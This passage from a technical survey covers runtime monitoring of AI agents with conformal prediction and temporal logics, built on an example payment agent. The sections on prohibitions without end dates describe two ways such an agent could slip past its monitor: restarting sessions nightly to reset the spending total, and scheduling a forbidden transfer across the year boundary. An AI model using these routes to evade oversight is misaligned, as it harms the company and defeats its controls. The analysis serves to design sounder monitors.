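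A prohibition needs the whole-run version because a single violation breaks it. Under that version, both monitors left more than 60% of safe moments uncertified at the crossing with K = 16. For a Waymo rule that combined three conditions, both monitors certified 0.0% of moments, although 34% were safe. Each Waymo run lasted only 8.8 seconds, and a window of K = 16 covers 1.6 seconds.

A monitor can meet the random-moment guarantee and still miss many violations. One of the Waymo rules held at 96% of moments. On this rule, the semantic-basis monitor met its 90% guarantee but certified 31.9% of the violating moments as safe. Violations were so rare that these errors hardly affected the average. Under the whole-run guarantee, the monitor certified no violating moments as safe, but it certified only 52% of moments overall.

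### Embedding Temporal Logic

Clearance is easy to express as a number, but "the gripper is holding the cup" isn't. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define such predicates by example. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be close to the lists for similar scenes. The rule's writer supplies one or more reference images, and the predicate is true when

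d(z, z_ref) ≤ ε

where z is the embedding of the current image, z_ref is the embedding of the nearest reference, d is a distance and ε is a threshold. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) combines these predicates with the operators of LTL.

In one example, the rule is "always: the object is not grasped", and the reference images show an object that nobody is holding. Four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the references. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold of 0.409, so the rule fails at that frame, where the robot has grasped the object.

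Kapoor and colleagues choose ε in two ways. One maximises the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of real occurrences that the monitor detects). The other uses conformal prediction:

1. In each calibration run, find all the frames in which the event really occurs.
2. Record the largest distance among them. Any smaller threshold would miss that frame.
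3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as ε, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, n is the number of runs and α is the allowed failure probability.

If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1 − α the monitor detects every frame in which the event occurs. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a threshold large enough to flag every possible image would satisfy it.

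This rule suits forbidden events, where a miss is the dangerous error. For a permission such as "approved", the threshold should limit false detections instead.

The first experiment used a simulated car whose true position was known. For the rule "avoid the corner with the obstacle", the conformal threshold detected 92% of the frames in which the car was too close, but 30% of its detections were false. For "reach the goal", it had 93% recall and 79% precision, compared with 83% and 87% for the F1 threshold. On a simulated grasping task, however, the conformal threshold found only 88% of the relevant frames, while the F1 threshold found 99.9%.

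On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL with the F1 threshold averaged an F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based methods. With the conformal threshold, ETL averaged 0.789.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested ETL on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. On five tasks with several phases, ETL averaged an F1 score of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small vision-language model from 2024, so the comparison is of little use for judging current models.

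Another DROID test used 10 runs for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The predicate "the gripper has released the object" had a recall of 100% and a precision of 16%. It agreed with the true labels on only 16% of frames, so it must have been true on nearly every frame. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor identified the order "hold, then release" correctly in all 15 runs. But they had selected runs that contained this sequence, and a "release" predicate that is almost always true will produce it whenever "hold" is detected. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence that the monitor can track order.

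### Events that are easier to show than to define

Examples can help when people recognise an event but can't write a test for it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) considers safety rules that may need a pilot's judgment. Its monitor compares the aircraft's predicted state with past safe and unsafe states and warns the pilot if the prediction is too close to the unsafe ones. In *AnySafe* (2025), an example given while a robot is running can specify something new for it to avoid.

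However, an example doesn't specify which of its features matter. A photograph of a spill on a kitchen floor may be closer to a photograph of the same floor clean than to one of a spill in a corridor. Mootz and colleagues measured this problem using 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other. In the planner's encoder, the two scenes were typically about 100,000 times closer together than dangerous scenes from different pairs, and the filter couldn't separate any of the pairs. With the separate safety encoder, the filter separated 86% of them.

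That encoder learned from about 96,000 actions labelled by the simulator. For an event that nobody can define, people would have to label the data and agree on borderline cases. ETL's conformal threshold also requires labelling, because somebody must mark every frame of the calibration runs in which the event occurs. The owners can provide examples instead of writing a definition, but their labels then define the event.

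Similarity is also a poor test for events that someone may want to fake. A forged approval form is designed to resemble a genuine one, so the payment agent's owners shouldn't define "approved" as "looks like this form".

### When the agent changes its surroundings

Exchangeability is hard to justify when an agent's actions affect what it is predicting. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a tube around it, with a radius set by conformal prediction. A smaller radius lets the car drive closer, which changes how the pedestrian walks, so the old calibration data no longer apply.

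The target was for the pedestrian to stay inside the tube in 90% of runs. With a single calibration at the start, this figure fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed at first, because each new radius came from data collected under the previous plan. The figure recovered only when the plans stopped changing much. These failures were wrong predictions, not collisions, but the car's safety guarantee depended on the predictions.

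Choosing actions well can also take an agent outside the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions, so their bound doesn't cover the actions of a planner that is trying to reach a goal. The filter with the separate safety encoder still reduced the share of runs that ended in a wall collision from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in a block collision from 11% to 1%. A planner that had learned to exploit the filter's mistakes would be a harder test.

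### Margins for shifted distributions

One reply is to assume a limit on how different the new runs can be. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the distance between the old and new distributions is at most ε (a different quantity from ETL's threshold). If they measure this by total variation, no event's probability can change by more than ε, and the rule for choosing the margin becomes

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

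For the delivery robot with δ = 0.2, a shift of up to 0.1 raises p from 8 to 9 and the margin from 0.9 to 1.4 metres. A shift of 0.2 makes the margin infinite, as does any ε at least as large as δ. A monitor that may fail in only 1% of runs therefore has an infinite margin under even a 1% shift.

Small physical changes can use up the whole allowed failure rate, δ. In a simulated drone swarm, Zhao and colleagues lowered the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and estimated a shift, ε, of up to 0.172 in the monitor's errors. They set δ = 0.2, and the robust method reached its 80% target while ordinary conformal prediction fell short. The robust margin would have been infinite at δ = 0.1. They estimated ε from runs of the changed system, which an owner wouldn't have before deployment.

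If some deployment data are available, the owners can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for learned STL rules. The method depends on a good estimate of how much more common each kind of run has become, and it cannot account for situations that never appeared in the calibration data.

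Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead calculate how much the agent's next change of plan could alter its surroundings, and add that amount to the margin. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest data support. When q is no larger than r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how strongly a change of radius can affect other agents' movements. In a test with simulated drones, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. By the fifth update it was about 1 metre. In the car simulation, this method kept the pedestrian inside the tube at the target rate throughout. It requires a safe starting radius, a known limit on how strongly others react, and new data after every update (1,000 runs each time in the car simulation). The drone test was easier, since the other drones had learned to fly among agents that avoid collisions,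 and every method tested kept all runs safe.

Strong reactions to a predictor may make any useful guarantee impossible. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study predictors that people react to, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. Let L be the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the predictor. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee, in every such environment, both correct coverage and predictions that rule anything out. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 for L = 0.5 and 100 for L = 0.9. This is a worst-case result, so a particular environment with a large L may still be manageable. But the payment agent's owners have no obvious way to measure how strongly suppliers will adapt to its checks.

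Owners can also limit how far the agent's behaviour departs from behaviour they have already tested. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy and a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. If the new policy would take an action three times as often as the safe one, each instance of that action in the old data counts three times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. The method uses these estimates to cap the ratio of the new frequency to the old, and rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay under the cap. The guarantee limits the average loss, such as the share of actions that break a constraint, so it still permits occasional violations. It also assumes that the world responds to each action as it did before. An action that the safe policy never takes has no finite ratio, so the cap excludes it. This would stop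 the payment agent from trying any new way to pay, even a harmless one.

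## Prohibitions with no end date

The guarantees for sensor data covered a few seconds or one run of known length. R1 has no such limit, since its ban on paying unapproved suppliers never expires. As a result, a monitor can't confirm that the agent has kept the rule, a learner can't be sure of having learned it, and a history without violations is weak evidence that the agent will comply in the future.

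### Verdicts that never arrive

A monitor observes only the beginning of a trace, so its verdict depends on what could still follow. It outputs "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every one violates it, and "?" otherwise.

| Step | What happens | Never leak | Eventually report | Answer every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request arrives | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | The agent answers it | ? | ? | ? |
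| 3 | The agent files its report | ? | true | ? |
| 4 | The agent leaks a record | false | true | ? |

"Never leak" can't reach "true", because a leak could follow any clean beginning.

Bollig defines a formula as monitorable if every finite prefix has some finite extension on which the monitor outputs "true" or "false". "Never leak" is monitorable because a leak can follow any prefix that has none. Monitorability therefore guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. For a plain prohibition, that verdict can only be "false", so if the agent always complies, the monitor outputs "?" (inconclusive) forever.

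"Answer every request", or G(request → F answer), is not monitorable because no finite prefix determines whether the agent satisfies or violates it. After any prefix, the agent might answer everything from then on, which satisfies the formula, or ignore the next request forever, which violates it. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) uses almost the same rule, "Every request is acknowledged", as its example of a property that no monitor can decide. Adding a deadline fixes this, because any violation of "answer every request within ten steps" occurs at an identifiable step.

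Some formulas that fail the definition are still worth monitoring. One example is "either the company closes the account at the next step, or the agent reconciles it over and over". If the company closes the account at the next step, the monitor outputs "true". Otherwise it outputs "?" forever. In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) argue that developers shouldn't discard such formulas, since a monitor can still verify them in part.

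Another option is to make "?" more informative. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a four-valued version of LTL that replaces "?" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". If an agent hasn't leaked anything so far, the verdict on "never leak" would be "presumably true". But the verdict would be the same after one step as after a million, so it doesn't indicate how likely a leak is.

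A monitor can confirm a prohibition if it has enough information about the system, although the usual definition assumes that any event can follow any other. Bollig also describes a system in which a certain signal guarantees that no error will ever occur, so the monitor outputs "true" when it detects the signal. Similarly, if the company cancels the payment agent's bank credentials and the agent has no other way to pay, a monitor could report that the agent kept R1.

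### What a learner can guarantee

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL formulas an agent can learn to satisfy by trial and error, with a good result guaranteed after finitely many trials.

Their environments are Markov decision processes. These have finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but it can try actions and return to the initial state. It has to output a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

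Yang and colleagues call a formula learnable if a single algorithm has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for it in every such environment, however the states are labelled. This means that for any ε and δ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee also requires that the number of samples the algorithm needs grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

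A formula is provably learnable exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some horizon H, the first H steps of any trace settle whether that trace satisfies the formula. "No leak in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "no leak ever" and "eventually report" are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. In the simplest pair, the agent starts in state g and must never reach state q. It has two actions, and each moves it out of g with a small probability p and otherwise changes nothing. In the first environment, action 1 leads to a safe state h and action 2 leads to q. In the second, the two destinations are swapped. The agent can't leave h or q.

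Until the learner has seen the agent leave g, the two environments look identical. Any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. A learner that has seen no departure will therefore output a bad policy at least half the time in at least one of them. The chance of seeing no departure in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. To fail with probability at most δ, the learner needs

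½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 5%, the minimum number of samples is:

| Chance p of leaving g per try | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| One in a million | about 2.3 million |

The learner doesn't know p, and for any fixed number of samples there is a p small enough to defeat it.

With a finite horizon, a transition that is too rare to find is also too rare to matter. If p is one in a billion and the rule covers 10,000 steps, an agent that always takes the wrong action reaches q with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Without a time limit, the same agent is certain to reach q eventually.

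Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. For each one, they find an endlessly repeating trace where, after any number of steps, a different continuation could reverse the verdict. For "never leak", the trace is an endless series of steps without a leak. They then label the states of the paired environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h.

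Finitary rules can still take many samples to learn. Yang and colleagues give a sample bound for them that grows with the third and fourth powers of the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long multiplies the bound by 1,000 to 10,000. They also tested existing learning algorithms on the paired environments and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

A company can still enforce R1 despite the theorem, because a payment is the agent's own action and a gate can block it without any learning. The theorem matters more for prohibitions on consequences. An agent told that no customer record may ever become public might have to learn by trial which storage provider will eventually leak, and no number of leak-free months would guarantee the right choice.

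### Guarantees under extra assumptions

One reply is to assume a known minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.1%, the learner in the example needs only a few thousand samples. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, prove a guarantee for all of LTL when the learner knows how long a run takes to show its permanent behaviour. This is a time T within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice.

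A minimum transition probability gives an upper bound on T, but the bound can be far too large to use. In a small grid experiment by Perez and colleagues, T was 19 steps. The smallest transition probability in that grid was 0.2, and with that value their formula gives a bound of about 22 billion steps.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes a known minimum, and lets the learner restart the environment after each episode. It bounds the total regret, which is the gap between the learner's chance of satisfying the formula and the best possible chance, added up over all episodes. The average regret per episode tends to zero, and owners can calculate a bound on it at any point and stop training when that bound is small enough. But the bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.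 For a prohibition, total regret is the expected number of avoidable violating episodes, so 100 times as much training could mean ten times as many avoidable violations.

Even checking a finished policy requires an assumption of this kind. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) considers a fixed policy that has to reach a target with probability 1. One way to prove that it does is to give each state a nonnegative score that, outside the target, falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average, so the policy can't avoid the target forever. The paper proves that no number of samples based only on the size of the environment and the allowed failure probability is enough to find or check such a proof, because a single necessary transition may be too rare to appear. Knowing the minimum transition probability makes it possible to learn a valid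 proof.

Prohibitions are hard to check by testing, as are requirements that something must happen. A policy that can never cause a leak and one that causes a leak once in a billion steps will usually produce identical test results.

Owners will rarely know the minimum probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that such parameters are typically unknown and offers a guarantee that doesn't require them. Its algorithm is certain to approach the best policy in the limit, but nobody can tell in advance when the policy will be good enough. For a payment agent in an open world, setting a minimum of, say, one in a million would mean assuming that nothing rarer ever happens, which is false.

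### Discounting late violations

Another option is to change the rule so that the distant future matters less. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, attach a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator. A run that first breaks "always p" at step n scores 1 − λ^n, and a run that never breaks it scores 1. They prove that the discounted logic is PAC-learnable without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

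With λ = 0.99, the scores are:

| First violation | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0.096 |
| Step 100 | 0.634 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.99996 |
| Never | 1 |

An agent that leaks the customer database at step 1,000 therefore scores almost the same as one that never leaks it. Moving λ closer to 1 only delays the step after which a violation barely lowers the score.

Discounting can make it optimal to break a rule. Suppose the agent must eventually finish a task and must never break a rule, but can finish only by breaking the rule. Under the discounted logic, finishing at step n scores λ^n, and the score for both requirements together is the smaller of the two. Obeying the rule forever scores 0 because the task never gets done. The best policy is to obey for about 69 steps and then break the rule, which scores about 0.5. Under ordinary LTL, no run satisfies both requirements, so breaking the rule gains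 nothing.

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, a later paper, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a general condition that explains why discounting works. An objective is learnable if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps score within ε of each other. Discounted reward machines meet this condition, as does a variant of LTL in which each operator expires after a random time. "Never" can't meet it because, for every H, a trace with no violation scores 1, while a trace that matches it for H steps and then has a violation scores 0.

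### How often current methods break the rules

The theorem concerns the worst environment, so current methods might still do well in ordinary ones. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that train an agent once and then give it new LTL formulas. The agents move through grids of letters, drive robots between coloured zones, or control a robot arm. One infinite-horizon rule is to keep returning to blue, go to green after each visit, and never touch yellow or magenta.

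Guo and colleagues ran each method 500 times on each type of task. The table gives the range of violation rates across the three settings.

| Method | Unseen finite tasks | Infinite-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 10–17% | 18–56% |
| DeepLTL | 2–13% | 3–37% |
| GenZ-LTL | 0–1% | 0–5% |

GenZ-LTL treats the prohibitions as hard constraints, while the other two use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky. That difference probably explains much of GenZ-LTL's advantage.

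Some of the increase on infinite-horizon tasks may occur simply because these tasks continue until the time limit, which gives the agent more chances to break the rule, whereas a finite task ends when the agent succeeds. The table has no success rates for infinite-horizon tasks because no finite run can show that an agent would keep returning to blue forever. Guo and colleagues set the success rate to zero by definition and counted useful visits instead.

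A violation rate of 5% per run is high for a prohibition. At that rate, an agent would more likely than not break the rule within 14 independent runs. Even a method with no violations in 500 independent runs could have a true rate of up to 0.6%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

### What a clean history is worth

Suppose the payment agent has taken 10,000 steps without a violation. Assume that the monitor catches every violation and that each step independently has the same chance r of one. The owners can be 95% confident that r is at most 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a run of 10,000 steps without a violation would have only a 5% chance.

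At that rate, the next 10,000 steps also have only a 5% chance of being clean. The clean history is therefore compatible with a 95% chance of a violation over the next stretch of the same length. In general, after n clean steps, the highest chance of a violation in the next m steps is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

| Clean steps so far | Upper bound on the rate | Highest chance of a violation in the next 10,000 steps |
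|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3% |

The company would need about 584,000 clean steps to bring the last figure down to 5%. If the rule has no end date, m has no limit, and the highest chance approaches 100% as m grows, however long the clean history is.

The 95% is a worst case rather than a forecast. Someone who initially considered every value of r equally likely would put the chance of a violation in the next 10,000 steps at about 50%. Someone who knows that a gate blocks every unapproved payment could reasonably put it much lower, though the clean history alone would not justify that estimate.

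The count should include only steps at which the agent could have broken the rule. If only 200 of the 10,000 steps were payments to new suppliers, the upper bound is about 1.5% per such payment. A year in which the agent mostly read invoices would provide almost no evidence about R1. If the monitor catches only half of all violations, the upper bound doubles.

The calculation also assumes that next year's steps will resemble last year's, which may stop being true if the company gives the agent new tools or a supplier starts sending fraudulent invoices.

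### Giving the rule an end

The usual way around these problems is to make the rule finite. If the company judges each year as a finite trace, the monitor can output "true" on 31 December, and the fixed horizon makes the rule learnable, but the verdict covers only that year. If "pay" becomes true only when the money moves, an agent can use 31 December to schedule a forbidden transfer for 2 January without breaking the rule in the old year. The bank then carries out the transfer in the new year without any action by the agent, so a monitor that reads only the agent's actions won't detect it.

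A rule that covers a single fixed time window has the same weakness. For example, "no leak in the first 30 days" permits a leak on day 31. With a moving window, as in "at every moment, no leak in the past 30 days", the monitor can give a definite answer each day, but "at every moment" means the rule again has no end date. Nothing is wrong with such a rule, but it is no easier to confirm or learn than the original.

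Past-time formulas have the same limitation. They determine definitively whether the agent has complied so far, but not whether it will comply next year, which a learner or an owner may want to know. The monitor also has to store everything relevant from the past. If the company deletes old log entries, a monitor rebuilt from the remaining log could miss an approval or a violation.

Ending the session is the riskiest of these repairs because it can remove the monitor's memory. Suppose the company restarts the agent every night and the monitor starts again in its initial state. The effect depends on the rule:

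- "Never leak" survives, because a run is clean exactly when every session in it is clean.
- R1 becomes too strict. If an approval comes on Monday and the payment on Tuesday, Tuesday's monitor sees a payment without an approval.
- R2 becomes too weak, because each session starts with a total of zero.

Suppose the agent pays the same supplier $40,000 on three successive days, and nobody adds the second signature that R2 requires above $50,000.

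| Day | Payment | Total in the monitor | True 30-day total | Monitor's verdict on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | No violation |
| 2 June | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | No violation |
| 3 June | $40,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 | No violation |

If the agent restarts every night, it could pay one supplier $1.5 million in 30 days without a second signature or an alarm, even if it doesn't intend to evade the limit. If it can end its own sessions and its training rewards completed payments, it could also learn to restart whenever it approaches the limit.

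In reinforcement learning, a restart returns the whole environment to its initial state. But restarting a company's agent doesn't reverse the payments it has already made, so the monitor should load recent payments from the company's ledger at the start of every session. Otherwise, a restart would give the agent a new allowance.

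## Counts, totals and limits over time

A monitor that loads recent payments from the company's ledger still has to add them up, and LTL has no operator for addition. LTL can limit how often something happens, but the limit must be a fixed number written into the formula.

### Counting to a fixed limit

The rule "at most two payments" forbids a third:

¬F(pay ∧ X F(pay ∧ X F pay))

The part after ¬ describes a payment, then a later payment, then another. Each X moves on to the next step, which prevents one payment from being counted twice. The trace {pay} {} {pay} satisfies the rule, and {pay} {pay} {} {pay} violates it at the fourth step.

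A temporal-logic formula that limits an agent to k payments needs k + 1 nested copies of "pay", so a limit of 100 needs 101 copies. The matching automaton has k + 2 states, one for each count from 0 to k and one for "violated".

For some rules, this growth is unavoidable. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, consider runs in which one event happens k times without another event in between, such as k payments without an audit. Any LTL formula for this must nest at least k − 1 "until" operators. Their remedy is to attach a count to "until" and "eventually". "At most two payments" becomes

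¬F[#pay ≥ 3] true

and a limit of 1,000 changes only the number. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that every formula of this logic has an equivalent in ordinary LTL, although it may be exponentially longer. The counts make rules shorter but don't make any new rule expressible.

### Every second payment

Suppose auditors require a signature on every second payment. No LTL formula can express this rule, but a reward machine can track it with only two states, "the next payment may be unsigned" and "the next payment must be signed", switching between them at each payment.

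Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved this for a simpler property, "p holds at every even step", with steps numbered from 0. A tempting formula is

p ∧ G(p → X ¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p)

but this forces p to alternate. It rejects a run in which p always holds, even though p then holds at every even step.

Wolper's proof uses traces in which p holds for the first i steps, fails at step i, and holds forever afterwards. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n, because its "next" operators can't reach step i from the start of the trace, and "always", "eventually" and "until" don't count steps. But the property holds when i is odd and fails when i is even, so the formula must be wrong for either i = n + 1 or i = n + 2. The same argument applies to the auditors' rule, which is equivalent to this property on traces where every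 step is a payment.

LTL expresses exactly the star-free languages, a standard result that *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (Newman and Plummer, 2026) cites. A star-free language is a set of sequences that can be built from single symbols using union, complement and concatenation, without the "star" that repeats a pattern any number of times. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) lists equivalent descriptions, including first-order logic with an order on the steps. LTL formulas can be translated into this logic because each LTL operator is a statement about earlier and later steps. For example, "eventually p" means that there is a step, now or later, at which p holds.

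Another equivalent description uses counter-free automata, which never cycle through two or more states when the same input repeats. The automaton for "at most two payments" is counter-free because it only moves forward, from 0 to 1 to 2 to "violated". The auditors' machine isn't counter-free, because repeated payments make it switch back and forth.

Wolper closes this gap by adding an operator for each pattern that a right-linear grammar can generate. The extended logic covers everything a finite automaton can recognise, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable stays in the same complexity class. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) includes a smaller addition, predicates that are true at every m-th step. These can express "every second step", but not "every second payment" when a varying number of other events falls between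 payments. For that, the logic has to count payments modulo two. *When Do You Start Counting?* (Ho and Madnani, 2024) mentions extensions of LTL that do this and stay in LTL's complexity class.

### Comparing two counts

No finite automaton can enforce the rule "there are never more payments than invoices". An automaton with n states can receive anywhere from 0 to n invoices, which gives n + 1 possible inputs, so at least two of them, say i and j invoices with i < j, must leave it in the same state. If j payments follow, the rule is broken after i invoices but not after j, yet the automaton gives the same verdict in both cases. Reward machines also have finitely many states, so they can't enforce the rule either.

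A program needs only one integer for this rule. It adds 1 for each invoice, subtracts 1 for each payment, and raises an alarm if the result falls below zero. Counting LTL can express the rule too, if its constraints may subtract one count from another:

¬F[#pay − #invoice ≥ 1] true

But Laroussinie and colleagues prove that subtraction makes the logic undecidable. No algorithm can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable, or whether every run of a given system satisfies it. Their proof uses two-counter machines, simple computers that can increment, decrement and test two counters. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine ever halts. They build a system whose runs simulate the machine but may take the wrong branch when it tests a counter for zero. A formula that compares the number of increments with the number of decrements detects every such error, so an algorithm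 for the logic would also determine whether the machine halts.

Undecidability matters most to a company that wants to prove, before deployment, that its agent can never break the rule. A monitor that checks one run as it happens can still use the single integer.

Some of these proofs become possible again for simpler systems. Decker, Habermehl and colleagues (2017), in *Model-checking Counting Temporal Logics on Flat Structures*, show that checking is decidable if each state lies on at most one simple loop. A payment agent doesn't meet this condition, because it can return from its idle state to reading mail or to sending payments, in any order. For such systems, Decker and Pirogov (2019), in *Flat Model Checking for Counting LTL Using Quantifier-Free Presburger Arithmetic*, check only runs that switch between loops a limited number of times, and then raise the limit. Any violation this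 search finds is real, but it can miss violations in runs that switch more often than the limit allows.

### The spending limit

R2 limits the money sent to one payee in any 30 days. A simpler rule to start with is a lifetime cap of $50,000 for one payee, with all payments in whole dollars.

The allowed totals run from $0 to $50,000, so an automaton needs 50,001 states plus one for "violated". The total never falls, so the automaton is counter-free and LTL can express the rule. Sixteen propositions can encode any payment up to $65,535 in binary, and one more can represent anything larger. However, the resulting formula would be impractical to write or check.

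With a hundred payees, there are 50,001^100 possible combinations of totals, or about 10^470. A monitor can avoid tracking combinations by running a separate automaton for each payee, with about five million states in total. A learner may not be able to treat the totals separately, because its best next action can depend on all of them at once.

With a moving window, the agent also needs the dates of payments. In this example, two suppliers have received the same amount by 20 June, but the agent can't treat them alike on 2 July, because the payments of 1 June are no longer in the window.

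| Supplier | Paid on 1 June | Paid on 20 June | Still in the window on 2 July | After another $30,000 on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $45,000, allowed |
| B | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000, needs a second signature |

The automaton therefore has to store how much the agent paid on each of the last 30 days. For one payee alone, there are about 3.5 × 10^108 ways to spread at most $50,000 over 30 days in whole-dollar amounts.

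Storing these totals takes little computer memory. Two bytes can hold any whole-dollar total up to $65,535, so a hundred lifetime totals fit in 200 bytes, and one payee's 30 daily totals fit in 60. The automaton is enormous because it needs a separate state for every combination of totals those bytes could hold.

An open list of payees is a harder problem for propositional logic. With n propositions, a step can have at most 2^n labels. Once there are more payees than labels, at least two payees must share a label. A formula then can't distinguish paying one of them $30,000 twice, which breaks R2, from paying each of them $30,000 once, which doesn't.

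### Limits within a time window

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a timed logic, extends LTL by attaching time intervals to its operators, so a formula can require a receipt within two days of a payment. MITL can't express "at most k events in every M units of time", which Ho and Madnani illustrate with a limit on how often a computer switches between tasks. The usual remedy is to add an operator for "at least k times within this interval". "At most ten payments in any 30 days" can then be written as "it is never true that at least eleven payments fall within the next 30 days".

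Whether a timed logic needs this operator can depend on which time constants it allows. *When is Metric Temporal Logic Expressively Complete?* (Hunter, 2012) compares metric temporal logic, which can also refer to exact moments such as "in exactly one day", with first-order logic over the same constants. If the constants are whole numbers, metric temporal logic is less expressive, but adding "at least n times in the next unit of time" makes the two equally expressive. If fractions are allowed, they are equally expressive without that operator.

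These operators count payments rather than dollars, so a $1 transfer uses up as much of the limit as a $50,000 transfer. Rules about amounts of money need arithmetic. Demri and Gascon study a version of LTL whose basic statements can add and compare integer counters. This logic is undecidable in general, so they look for decidable fragments by limiting, for example, the number of variables. ContrAgent's numeric predicates avoid the problem by keeping the arithmetic outside the formula.

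Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) has time windows and can also refer to particular payees and amounts. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, add sums and other operations familiar from database queries, and give a monitoring algorithm. In simplified notation, R2 becomes

G ∀v (SUM(a : P[0,30) pay(id, v, a)) ≤ 50,000 ∨ second_signature(v))

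Here P[0,30) means "at some time in the last 30 days", id is the transfer's number, v is the payee and a is the amount. The sum includes all transfers to v in that period. The same formula applies to every payee, including suppliers the company adds later.

A monitor can update such a sum by adding each new payment and subtracting each payment that leaves the window. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* describes a monitor for a related logic. This monitor supports counts and sums, uses a specialised algorithm for moving windows, and has a formal proof of correctness.

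The next table compares the computational complexity of these logics. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, while EXPSPACE allows exponential growth. The last column assumes a simple limit such as those above.

| Logic | Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable | What a monitor has to store |
|---|---|---|
| LTL with the limit written out | PSPACE | A count up to the limit |
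| Counting LTL without subtraction | EXPSPACE | A count up to the limit |
| Counting LTL with subtraction | Undecidable | One integer for each difference |
| MITL with counting | EXPSPACE | The dates of the last k payments |
| LTL with integer arithmetic | Undecidable | The current value of each counter |
| MFOTL with sums | Undecidable | Payments in the window, for every payee |

### Counters for reinforcement learners

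*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the current label and which counters are zero, and it can add a fixed integer to each counter.

In the running example, a robot must observe the letter A N times, then B once, then C exactly N times. The machine needs only two working states. In the first, it adds 1 to a counter for every A, and in the second, it subtracts 1 for every C. When the counter returns to zero, the machine gives a reward of 1.

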